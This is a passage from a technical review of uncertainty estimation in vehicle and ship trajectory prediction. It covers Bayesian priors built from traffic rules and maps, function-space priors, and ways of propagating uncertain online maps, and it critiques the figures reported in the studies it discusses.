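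They also tested the methods under unfamiliar conditions. Each component of the wind was 50 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 30 in training, and the random disturbances to the rotors were up to twice as strong. The physics again reduced the neural process's error, from 8.7 to 2.8 for acceleration and from 1.9 to 0.5 for rotation rate. The deep Kalman filter was still better for acceleration, at 1.8, but worse for rotation rate, at 1.3.

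Hunter and Enyioha plotted the error bounds for these flights and described them as generally accurate, but gave no coverage figure. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee may fail in such conditions because it requires new errors to resemble the past errors used to set the correction. The experiment therefore supports using explicit physics to improve accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but does not measure its effect on calibration there.

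## Turning rules and maps into priors for neural networks

Unlike a hybrid filter, a network that predicts vehicle paths directly from images contains no equations of motion, and none of its millions of weights represents a lane or a traffic rule. Designers can still supply knowledge before training by giving the network a prior.

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights $\theta$ as uncertain and combines a prior with the training data $D$:

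$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The system predicts by averaging the outputs of networks drawn from this posterior. The variation among those outputs measures epistemic uncertainty, as in a deep ensemble.

### What a default prior implies

According to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), the most common prior is also the simplest. It gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Its effect on predictions can be strong and hard to foresee, even though it looks neutral.

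Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 features, all equal to 1 or −1, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability with the sigmoid function. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 10. For any given input, 77% of the classifiers drawn from this prior are more than 95% confident before training. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, only 0.3% are.

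In larger networks, a standard Gaussian prior can have unintended effects. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) drew image classifiers from such a prior. Each classifier assigned almost all images to just a few classes, although the average over many classifiers was close to uniform. The prior therefore favoured networks that ignore their input.

The same study examined the cold posterior effect, in which a Bayesian network predicts better with an artificially sharpened posterior. Sharpening should not help if the prior and the rest of the model are right. Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove the effect. The prior may not be the only cause. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, other priors removed the effect in simple fully connected networks but slightly increased it in ResNets, a common type of image network. *Prior Choice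 and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites another explanation, that the effect comes largely from the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes some researchers' argument that the default Gaussian priors are sufficient and that knowledge belongs in the network's architecture. An architecture can express that a shifted image shows the same object, but it is a clumsy way to express that cars stay on the road. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) explains that, under the default prior, the outputs of very wide networks follow a Gaussian process whose covariance depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each neuron. That covariance determines how smoothly the outputs vary and contains no information about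 roads.

Designers can turn rules and maps into priors for a neural network in two main ways. They can learn a prior on the weights from a task that expresses the knowledge, or place the prior on the network's outputs.

### Learning a prior from the drivable area

Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022), in *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, took the first approach with CoverNet, a network that predicts where a vehicle will go. CoverNet receives an image of the scene from above, including the map and the recent movements of nearby road users. It then assigns a probability to each path in a fixed set of candidates. The method works as follows:

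1. Group the trajectories recorded in the training data into a set of candidates. In the main experiments there were 415, spaced about 4 m apart.
2. For every training scene, use the map to label each candidate 1 if it lies entirely within the drivable area and 0 if it does not.
3. Starting from the default Gaussian prior, train the network to predict these labels. The result is a distribution over the weights, with a mean and a standard deviation for each one.
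4. Use that distribution as the prior for the real task, in which the correct answer is the candidate closest to the path the vehicle actually took.

The labels in step 2 are easy to produce because they don't require a record of where any vehicle went. They also provide useful information. If 100 of the 415 candidates stay on the road, spreading the probability evenly over those 100 gives an NLL of 4.61, compared with 6.03 for all 415. But the labels do not distinguish likely on-road paths from unlikely ones. They can also be wrong even with a perfect map, because the candidate closest to a vehicle's true path may leave the road when the vehicle did not.

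In step 4, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,q_0(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $q_0$ is the distribution from step 3, $q$ is the new one, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $q_0$. For each weight, this divergence includes the term $(\mu-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$, where $\mu$ is the weight's new mean, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are its mean and standard deviation in the prior. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the divergence if $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if $\sigma_0$ is 1. The network therefore keeps the weights that the road task determined precisely and can freely change the others.

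The rule is a soft constraint, since enough recorded trajectories can outweigh it. The factor $\beta$ sets the rule's strength. Schlauch and colleagues set $\beta$ to one divided by the batch size, or 1/12, which weakens the prior much as sharpening the posterior does.

### Calibration with the drivable-area prior

The experiments used nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. One baseline was a variational CoverNet, which also has a distribution over its weights but starts from the default prior. Another was pre-training, which trains an ordinary CoverNet on the road labels and then on real trajectories, without constraining the weights to stay near their earlier values. A third added a penalty for off-road predictions to the training loss.

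| Model | ECE, 10% of data | ECE, all data | NLL, 10% of data | NLL, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoverNet | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
| Off-road penalty | 0.07 | 0.13 | 4.48 | 3.58 |
| Plain pre-training | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.36 | 3.24 |
| Variational, default prior | 0.07 | 0.03 | 4.53 | 3.14 |
| Variational, drivable-area prior | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.86 | 2.98 |

With 10% of the data, the drivable-area prior more than halved the ECE of the variational model. Plain pre-training used the same rule but had the worst calibration. It was less accurate than the model with the prior, even though its most likely paths stayed on the road more often (98% of the time, compared with 91%), because it had learned the rule too strongly. The method of adding a rule can therefore matter as much as whether the rule is true.

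The prior helped less as the data grew. It lowered the variational model's NLL by 0.67 with 10% of the data, 0.33 with half and 0.16 with all of it. This is expected, since a prior's influence should fade as evidence accumulates.

The calibration result did not hold for other sets of candidate paths. Using all the data, Schlauch and colleagues also tried a fine set of 2,206 paths and a coarse set of 64. The model with the default prior had a lower ECE on both, at 0.02 against 0.05 for the fine set and 0.03 against 0.05 for the coarse one. The model with the drivable-area prior still had a lower NLL, at 4.94 against 5.13 for the fine set and 1.73 against 1.84 for the coarse one. The drivable-area prior probably helped the model separate likely paths from unlikely ones without making its probabilities more accurate. An ECE of 0.05 is also large for the fine set, because the most likely candidate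 was correct only 6% of the time.

Small differences in ECE mean little here because the figures are averages of three runs, reported without standard deviations, and the study lists the same model's ECE as 0.03 in one table and 0.02 in another.

The informed model's calibration depended on uncertainty about the weights. Keeping only the mean of each weight raised the model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.18 with all the data. The means still reflected the rule, so the rule alone was not enough for good calibration.

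The comparison at 10% of the data is also confounded, because the team reduced the number of recorded trajectories but generated road labels for every scene. The informed model had therefore seen ten times as many images as the variational baseline, and some of its advantage may come from the extra images rather than the rule. Pre-training on the same images with unrelated labels would separate the two effects.

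Every CoverNet receives the map as part of its input image, including the models without the rule. These experiments therefore test whether it helps to teach a network in advance that the drivable area matters, not whether the map itself helps. Given the input, the conditional mutual information between map and outcome is zero. A network with unlimited data could learn the rule from the images, so the prior can help only while data are scarce. To measure the value of the map, researchers would also have to remove it from the image.

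### A less expensive version for SNGP

Training the variational model on 10% of nuScenes took about 120 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for an ordinary CoverNet. Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) reduced this to 8 hours in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* by using SNGP, which ties a single network's confidence to how far an input is from the training data.

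Only the output layer of an SNGP has a covariance for its weights, so only that layer gets a full prior. After training on the road labels, the output layer has weights $\theta_0$ with covariance $\Sigma_0$. Training on real trajectories then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_0)^{\top} \Sigma_0^{-1} (\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. (The published formula has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the network for moving away from the prior, so it is presumably a misprint.) For the hidden layers, a simpler penalty on the squared distance from the earlier weights replaces the one above.

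The method also carries the earlier certainty forward. The inverse covariance after the second stage is approximately

$$\Sigma^{-1} \approx H + \gamma\, \Sigma_0^{-1}$$

where $H$ comes from the real trajectories and $\gamma$ was 1 in the experiments. Since $H$ can only add certainty, the output layer remains at least as sure of its weights as it was after the road task, even if drivers then ignore the rule. The covariance of a Kalman filter has the same weakness.

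These were the NLLs on nuScenes, averaged over five runs:

| Share of data | Training examples | SNGP, default prior | SNGP, drivable-area prior | Plain pre-training of CoverNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 322 | 5.48 | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| 3% | 966 | 4.61 | 3.90 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 1,609 | 3.90 | 3.72 | 4.30 |
| 10% | 3,219 | 3.60 | 3.52 | 3.89 |
| 50% | 16,093 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 100% | 32,186 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

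With 322 examples, the SNGP with the default prior did only slightly better than giving all 415 candidates the same probability, which has an NLL of 6.03. The drivable-area prior lowered the SNGP's NLL by 1.08 with 322 examples and by 0.04 with the full dataset.

Schlauch and colleagues repeated the test on Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities. The benefit of the prior shrank in much the same way as the number of examples grew. With about 1,600 examples, the prior lowered the NLL by 0.18 on nuScenes and 0.21 on Argoverse 2. With about 16,100, the reductions were 0.05 and 0.04. Plain pre-training was slightly better than the informed SNGP on Argoverse 2 with more than about 48,000 examples, so the careful treatment of the prior matters mainly for small datasets.

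The top candidate was not always correct more often when NLL fell. With 3% of nuScenes, it was correct in 12.6% of cases, down from 13.4%, while the average rank of the correct candidate improved from 47th to 28th. The prior had mostly moved implausible paths down the list. The 2024 study did not report ECE, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in NLL came from calibration.

When the team trained models in Boston and tested them in Singapore, the prior lowered the NLL from 3.58 to 3.52. With the cities swapped, the NLL was 3.65 with or without the prior. Schlauch and colleagues suggest that the rule may be less useful in Singapore, where every model's predictions left the drivable area more often.

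The choice of rule may matter too. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, but the drivable area normally includes both sides of the road. A model trained in Boston can therefore predict cars on the wrong side in Singapore without breaking a rule that cars stay within the drivable area.

The road labels could be more useful if engineers generated them for the new city before collecting any trajectories there. Generating them would require little more than the city's map, but the study does not report such a test.

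### SHIFT and rules drafted by a language model

Someone has to translate each rule into labels, which is laborious when there are many rules. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) used a language model for part of this work. Their system, SHIFT, uses four rules: stay within the road boundaries, stop at red lights, respect the right of way, and give way to pedestrians at crossings.

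For each rule, the language model Llama 3.3 receives a plain-English description and relevant parts of the documentation for the nuScenes map software. It writes a Python function that checks whether a path obeys the rule, but it never estimates a probability. People review the function on sample scenes, and the approved version labels every candidate path.

The review is necessary because small differences in wording can change the code. The model's code sometimes tested whether a path "crosses" an area when it should have tested whether the two "intersect". In the geometry software, a path that lies entirely inside a pedestrian crossing intersects it but does not cross it. Manas and colleagues consider such errors tolerable in a soft prior. They found that the language model had much more difficulty writing rules that involve time, such as safe following distances.

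SHIFT also changes the network. It adds a term to SNGP for noise that varies with the input, so that the model can state more aleatoric uncertainty at a busy junction than on a straight road. To separate this change from the effect of the rules, the team removed rules and retrained the model on all of nuScenes:

| Model | NLL | Average rank of correct path |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP without rules | 3.23 | 13.25 |
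| SHIFT without rules | 3.19 | 12.73 |
| SHIFT, drivable area only | 3.20 | 12.34 |
| SHIFT, stopping rules only | 3.17 | 12.10 |
| SHIFT, all rules | 3.15 | 11.52 |

The text accompanying these results describes the drivable-area rule as "lowering NLL from 3.19 (no rules) to 3.20", which is an increase. The difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful, since the full system's NLL had a standard deviation of 0.03 over five runs. The gain of 0.04 from all the rules is more credible but still small, and no larger than the gain from the new output layer.

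The team ran this ablation only with the full dataset, where a prior seems to help least, judging by the 2024 results. The tests with less data did not include a version of SHIFT without rules. With 10% of the data, the ordinary SNGP had an NLL of 3.47 with the full set of rules, 3.52 with the drivable-area rule in the 2024 study, and 3.60 with no rules.

There is little direct evidence on calibration. With all the data, SHIFT had an ECE of 0.02, while the SNGP had 0.03 both with and without rules. Each figure had a standard deviation of 0.01. Manas and colleagues did not report ECE for the smaller datasets or for the tests in another city.

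The cross-city comparison also contains an error. It includes an SNGP labelled "without rules", with results that appear to come from the 2024 study. For three of the four combinations of cities, the averages are identical to those of the 2024 model with the drivable-area prior, not the model without it. For models trained and tested in Boston, the position errors also match the informed model in Boston, but the NLL and the rank match the informed model in Singapore. These are the NLLs from both studies:

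| Trained in → tested in | No prior (2024) | Drivable-area prior (2024) | Labelled "without rules" (2025) | SNGP, all rules (2025) | SHIFT, all rules (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Boston | 3.32 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Singapore → Singapore | 3.38 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| Boston → Singapore | 3.58 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Singapore → Boston | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.54 |

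The published comparison is therefore mostly between one rule and several, and it probably understates the value of having rules. For an SNGP trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the rules appear to lower the NLL by 0.06. The reduction is 0.12 against the 2024 model without a prior, although the two studies may have trained their models differently. The mistake does not change the NLL comparison for training in Singapore and testing in Boston, because both 2024 models scored 3.65. The tests with less data use the correct baseline.

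Even with the right baseline, the rules did not make the models consistently more robust to a change of city. When tested in Singapore, the SNGP without a prior had an NLL 0.20 higher if it was trained in Boston than if it was trained in Singapore. With all the rules, the difference was 0.17 for the SNGP and 0.24 for SHIFT. For tests in Boston, the difference was 0.33 for the SNGP without a prior, 0.38 for the SNGP with all the rules and 0.35 for SHIFT. The rules improved predictions in both cities, but a model trained in the other city remained at about the same disadvantage. None of the four rules specifies which side of the road to drive on, which differs between Boston and Singapore.

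SHIFT's input image also contains the map, with colours for drivable areas, lanes, walkways and stop lines. Manas and colleagues point out that the prior cannot teach the network about a feature missing from the image, such as a hidden traffic sign. They also acknowledge that the method does not check whether drivers follow the rules.

In all three studies, training spreads the rule across the weights, so an engineer who learns that the rule is wrong has to retrain the network.

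### Priors on the outputs

A function-space prior describes the network's outputs directly. The designer chooses some inputs and specifies what the outputs for them should look like before any labelled data arrive. For example, the designer could take map images from a new city and give every off-road path a low prior probability.

Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, used this idea to predict which molecules would act against malaria parasites. Chemists test only a small and biased selection of molecules, but predictions are most useful for molecules unlike those already tested. The team's method, Q-SAVI, maximises

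$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(y_D \mid f(x_D))\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f(x_D, x_C))\,\|\,p(f(x_D, x_C))\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the function the network computes, $x_D$ are the tested molecules with results $y_D$, and $x_C$ are extra molecules without results. The first term rewards the network for fitting the results. The second keeps its outputs close to the prior on both groups of molecules, including those that nobody has tested.

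At each training step, the extra molecules came from a collection of two million drug-like compounds. The prior gave each one a score of zero, equivalent to a 50% chance of being active, with wide uncertainty. It therefore combined specific knowledge of which molecules chemists might want to test with a general assumption that predictions about them should be uncertain.

Klarner and colleagues split 8,150 tested molecules into training and test sets in four ways. A random split makes the two sets similar. Splitting by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, makes them somewhat different, and splitting by weight or by clusters of similar molecules makes them very different. The table shows results for one of two ways of encoding the molecules. The ranking score is the probability that a model rates a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

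| Division | Ranking score: single network | Deep ensemble | Q-SAVI | Brier score: single network | Deep ensemble | Q-SAVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.603 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Weight | 0.577 | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Scaffold | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Random | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.681 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.090 |

Q-SAVI ranked molecules best when the test set was very different from the training set and worst when the two were similar. This supports the use of prior knowledge on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for better probabilities is weaker, because the Brier score clearly improved only when the data were split by weight, and better ranking may account for some of that improvement.

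The choice of 50% is also questionable. Liu and colleagues showed that equal probabilities are the safest forecast when nothing is known, but here only about 10% of the tested molecules were active. If that share held for new molecules, a constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%. Q-SAVI's scores show that its forecasts stayed well away from 50% on most test molecules. A prior centred on the known share might have worked even better.

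### Later function-space methods

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) provides the most direct test of calibration, using networks that estimate a simulator's settings from its output. On one benchmark, none of the ordinary Gaussian weight priors it compared was calibrated before training. Tuning the weight prior until the network's outputs resembled a chosen Gaussian process made coverage almost perfect. A forecast can be calibrated without being informative, like the base rate at the junction, so this is only a good starting point for training. The paper reports that starting there also leads to better-calibrated results when simulations are few.

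Matching a network to a chosen prior is difficult, and researchers have tried several methods. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, also adjusted the activation functions and found that a network with one wide hidden layer could then match complex priors. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a separate network to imitate random functions from the desired prior. *laplax* (2025), a software library paper, describes a method that lets users state, for example, that a function is periodic, and reports that doing so improved predictions.

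There is also a mathematical obstacle. The KL divergence between the functions a network can produce and a typical Gaussian process is infinite, so training cannot minimise it directly. Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, avoided the problem by comparing the network with the Gaussian process at a few chosen points. Their network predicts how quickly a ship's position, speed and course are changing, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a path. The penalty for each predicted rate is

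$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, f^{\top} K^{-1} f$$

where $f$ contains the network's outputs at the chosen points and $K$ is their covariance under the prior. Suppose two points are so similar that the prior gives their outputs a correlation of 0.9, with variances of 1. If both outputs are 1, the penalty is about 0.5. If one is 1 and the other −1, it is 10. The prior therefore favours smooth motion, but it contains no chart or shipping lane.

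Lee and colleagues tested the method on ships in New York Harbor, using the ships' broadcast positions. For each ship, they fitted a new model to 10 to 20 minutes of data and predicted the next 10 minutes. Compared with a default weight prior, the best version of the smoothness prior reduced the average position error from 3.03 to 2.66 km and the CRPS from 1.51 to 1.41 km. The NLL did not improve, going from 18.90 to 18.96.

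The results do not establish the team's conclusion that the prior improved calibration. They cover only 40 trajectories, and the CRPS varied so much between trajectories that each average has a standard error of about 0.1 km, as large as the improvement. The study also reports no coverage figures.

All the models were also inaccurate. A ship moving at 10 knots travels 3.1 km in 10 minutes, so forecasting that it stays in place would give an average error of about 1.5 km. The ships would have had to travel at about 17 knots for that forecast to do as badly as the best model. Lee and colleagues did not include this baseline or one that assumed constant speed and course.

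## Maps that are themselves uncertain

The drivable-area priors in the previous section treated the map as correct, but every map is an estimate. Road crews may repaint a junction the day after surveyors measure it. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, used data from a fleet of self-driving cars to measure how often such changes happen in six American cities. They divided each city into squares 30 m across and looked only at squares the fleet had visited at least five times in five months. Lane markings or pedestrian crossings changed in about 7 of every 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh, but in fewer than 1 of every 1,000 in Palo Alto.

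Simpler navigation maps have the same problem. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026), which predicts a car's path from its planned route, reports that outdated maps and errors in locating the car sometimes produced wrong routes.

Many newer systems build a local map from camera images as the vehicle drives. This avoids the cost of surveying but introduces other errors. Their networks draw lane dividers, road edges and crossings as chains of points. Parked vehicles can hide part of the road. *From Fragments to Global Maps* (2026) lists typical faults, including duplicated lines, broken or shortened lines, and lines that bend towards neighbouring markings.

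### Averaging over possible maps

Uncertain context should carry its own uncertainty into the forecast. If $x$ is the sensor data, $m$ a possible map and $y$ the outcome, the correct forecast is

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, m)\, p(m \mid x)\, dm$$

The system makes a forecast for each possible map and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its map. A common shortcut is to pick the most probable map and treat it as certain.

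Suppose the arrows on a lane are worn, and the mapping network gives an 80% chance that it is a left-turn lane and a 20% chance that it leads straight ahead. Drivers turn left 90% of the time from a left-turn lane and 20% of the time from a straight-ahead lane. Averaging over both maps gives a left-turn forecast of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, while using only the more likely map gives 90%. If the network's probabilities are right, 76% of drivers in such cases turn left, so the single-map forecast is overconfident by 14 percentage points. Its expected NLL is 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the averaged forecast. Averaging still requires calibrated map probabilities. If the 80% should have been 60%, the right forecast would be 62%.

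One way to approximate the integral is to generate many complete maps. In *MapDiffusion*, Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that turns random lines into a plausible map consistent with the camera images. Each run gives a different map, and the maps should disagree where the view is blocked. A forecasting system could make a prediction for each map and average the results, but the team did not test this. *Kinodynamic Motion Planning for Mobile Robot Navigation across Inconsistent World Models* (2025) describes a similar idea for off-road robots, in which the planner considers several versions of the map when it scores a route.

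### A spread for each map point

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, made existing mapping networks state how uncertain they were about each point. For each of a point's two coordinates, the network predicts a value $\mu$ and a scale $b$, which define a Laplace distribution. This has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and it made training more stable. Training minimises the NLL, which for a true coordinate $v$ is

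$$\log(2b) + \frac{|v - \mu|}{b}$$

The stated uncertainty generally grew with distance from the car and was larger where objects hid the road. Pedestrian crossings were also more uncertain at night.

A separate network, the predictor, receives $\mu$, $b$ and the class probabilities for each point, and forecasts where road users will go in the next three seconds. It learns from examples how much to rely on a point with a given $b$, rather than calculating the integral. If every $b$ were half its proper size, the predictor could learn to compensate, so better predictions are not evidence that the map's uncertainty is calibrated.

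Gu and colleagues tested four mapping networks with two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT, on nuScenes. For each road user, the predictors output six possible paths. The average error is the mean distance between the best of these paths and the true one. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the best path ends more than 2 m from the true endpoint.

Using map uncertainty improved HiVT's predictions with all four mapping networks. The largest reductions in the miss rate were about 15%, for example from 9.8% to 8.3% with the MapTR network. DenseTNT's results were mixed. Its average error rose by 4% with MapTRv2, a newer version of MapTR, and its miss rate rose from 15.2% to 15.9% with MapTRv2-Centerline, which also draws the centre of each lane.

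The predictors without $b$ also trained on the imperfect maps, so the comparison is fairer than it may appear. These predictors could learn how reliable the maps were on average, but not which points were unreliable.

### Errors that go together

Gu and colleagues treated a point's two coordinates as independent, which loses the direction of the error when a road edge runs diagonally. If the edge's position is uncertain by 1 m across the road and 0.1 m along it, the spread on each axis would be 0.71 m, which describes a circle.

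*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives each map point a full two-dimensional covariance, which includes the correlation between its coordinates that independent Gaussians leave out. With MapTR and HiVT, this reduced the average prediction error from 0.393 m with independent Gaussians to 0.385 m.

Neighbouring points can also share errors. If a camera is slightly misaligned, an entire lane line may shift sideways. Suppose a line has 20 points, each with an error of 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, the line's average position is off by about 0.11 m, but if the points move together, it is off by 0.5 m. A model that ignores this correlation may output the right uncertainty for every point and still be overconfident about the line.

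Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, therefore predicted a covariance for all the points on a line together. Predicting every entry directly made training unstable and often produced invalid covariance matrices, so they used

$$\Sigma = D + \kappa L L^{\top}$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains independent noise and $L$ describes movements that the points share, such as a sideways shift. Training starts with $\kappa = 0$, so the network learns the independent noise before the correlations.

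### When map uncertainty helps

Zhang and colleagues also investigated when map uncertainty is useful. They compared how much the car had turned in the past two seconds with how much it turned in the next two. In 52% of scenes the amounts were nearly equal, meaning the car was driving straight or turning steadily. In these scenes, adding Gu and colleagues' uncertainty to MapTRv2 and HiVT slightly raised the average prediction error, from 0.3466 m to 0.3490 m. In the other scenes it reduced the error, and the overall averages imply a fall from about 0.46 m to 0.44 m if every scene counts equally.

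The loss in steady motion is only 2.4 millimetres, and the figures have no standard deviations, so it may be due to chance. But map uncertainty plausibly did not help here, because a car's recent motion already predicts its path well when that motion is steady. As with other context, any real loss would come from imperfect training, not from the information itself.

Zhang and colleagues responded by running two predictors, one with map uncertainty and one without, and adding a gate, a small network that compares the predicted paths and sets the weight given to each. In steady motion, the predictor without uncertainty received an average weight of 0.82, compared with 0.37 otherwise. Gates that used camera images instead of predicted paths did worse. Some of the gate's benefit may come from combining two predictors, as in an ensemble. A control with two predictors of the same kind would measure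 that part of the benefit.

The team reported improvements of up to 23.6%. This figure is the reduction in DenseTNT's miss rate with MapTRv2-Centerline, relative to Gu and colleagues' method. The table compares the miss rates in the two studies:

| Map uncertainty | Reported by Gu and colleagues | Reported by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Independent spreads | 15.9% | 20.8% |
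| Covariance and gate | Not tested | 15.9% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, independent spreads did worse than no uncertainty. The new method improved on no uncertainty by 7.5%, but its miss rate was no better than the one Gu and colleagues originally reported for their own method. With HiVT and the same mapping network, the new method reduced the miss rate by only 2.4% relative to independent spreads.

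### Errors of position and errors of meaning

A map can put a line in the right place but give it the wrong meaning, for example by labelling a road edge as a lane divider. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two kinds of error separately. Its mapping network makes each prediction twice, using image features from different layers. The difference between the predicted positions measures positional uncertainty. For the class of a line, the system passes on the mean of the two probabilities and their squared difference. Probabilities of 90% and 50% have the same mean as two probabilities of 70%, but their squared difference is 0.16 instead of zero.

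Sun and colleagues justify this measure mathematically by assuming that the two predictions come from independent, identically distributed sets of weights. But the predictions use different layers, and only one uses dropout, so part of the difference between them comes from the design. The two predictions can also agree on a wrong answer.

With MapTR and HiVT, Gu and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.385 m. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 0.372 m with positional uncertainty alone, 0.364 m with uncertainty about meaning alone and 0.366 m with both. Uncertainty about meaning accounted for most of the gain in average error, although the miss rate was lowest with both. Sun and colleagues' method did not always help DenseTNT, whose miss rate with MapTRv2 was 42.3%, compared with 39.1% under Gu and colleagues' method. The study's reported 22% reduction in HiVT's miss rate with a mapping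 network called StreamMapNet also appears to be wrong, since its own figures imply about 8%.

These are the published results for HiVT with MapTRv2-Centerline:

| Map information | Average error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.379 m | 8.5% |
| Independent spreads (Gu and colleagues) | 0.373 m | 7.3% |
| Covariance for each point, with gate (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.366 m | 7.2% |
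| Position and meaning (Sun and colleagues) | 0.343 m | 5.7% |
| Covariance for each line (Gogoi and colleagues) | 0.342 m | 5.6% |
| Dataset's own map | 0.336 m | 5.4% |

The best methods almost match the dataset's own map, but the studies used different training settings. Gogoi and colleagues trained their mapping networks for 45 passes through the data instead of the usual 24, while the results without uncertainty appear to come from the shorter training. They also changed how the predictor receives class probabilities. With MapTR, that change alone reduced the miss rate for independent spreads from 9.0% to 8.0%, and adding the line covariance reduced it further to 6.5%.

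Planning systems can use map uncertainty too. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) passes it to a planner that rejects paths through areas where the road edge is uncertain. Added to an existing driving system, the full method reduced the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17%, and the rate at which planned paths left the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%. The method also checks separately for collisions with other road users, so map uncertainty may not explain the whole improvement. In a robot demonstration, *RICH-SLAM* (2026) used uncertainty to choose a longer route around a poorly mapped area.

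### Outdated, shifted and deleted maps

Researchers have also deliberately damaged maps to see how much systems depend on them. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) removed up to 10% of the map locations around each vehicle's true path. The errors of DenseTNT and another predictor, PRIME, increased several-fold. The errors of the study's own model, which also considers paths that do not follow the mapped lanes, increased by only 20–30%. These extra paths play a role similar to the off-road hypothesis in a classical tracker.

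*NavMapFusion* (2025) combines a navigation map with sensor data to build a more detailed map. When the researchers deleted more than 70% of the navigation map's lines, the resulting map was less accurate than one built from sensor data alone. The system sometimes omitted roads that its sensors could detect, because they were missing from the navigation map. Training with 10% of the lines randomly removed made the system more robust, with little loss of accuracy when the navigation map was complete.

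*D2HDMap* (2026) shifted and rotated its prior map to simulate errors in the vehicle's estimated position. In a model trained with such errors, mean average precision, a measure of how accurately the model finds map elements, fell from 44.8 to 38.8 with a typical shift of 0.5 m and to 31.8 with a typical shift of 2 m. A rotation of about 5 degrees without a shift lowered it to 34.7. A version trained without the errors scored 31.2 with the same rotation. On average, training with the errors raised the score by 3.9 points.

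Training with damaged maps resembles discounting an unreliable zone label, because the network learns how often its context is wrong. The discount will be wrong if errors are more or less frequent in use than in training. The errors may also be of a different kind. In Lambert and Hays's data, 83% of the frames with a real map change involved only lane markings, changes that random deletion does not reproduce well. Their networks, trained on artificial changes to detect outdated maps, also worked on real changes, but considerably less well.

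### What the scores leave out

The average error and miss rate ignore the probabilities that a predictor gives to its six paths. A predictor that gives the correct path a 90% chance scores the same as one that draws the same six paths but gives the correct one a 1% chance. The reported gains are therefore in accuracy, and calibration may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The tests with damaged maps also measured accuracy, either of paths or of the finished map, so they do not show whether the systems became less confident as their maps got worse.

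A basic calibration test for Gu and colleagues' map would check whether true coordinates lie within $3b$ of the prediction 95% of the time, as the Laplace distribution implies. It is hard to decide which true point corresponds to which predicted one, since both may be anywhere along the same line. If the network misses a line, there is no stated spread to check. Gu and colleagues cite the problem of matching points and leave calibration to future work.

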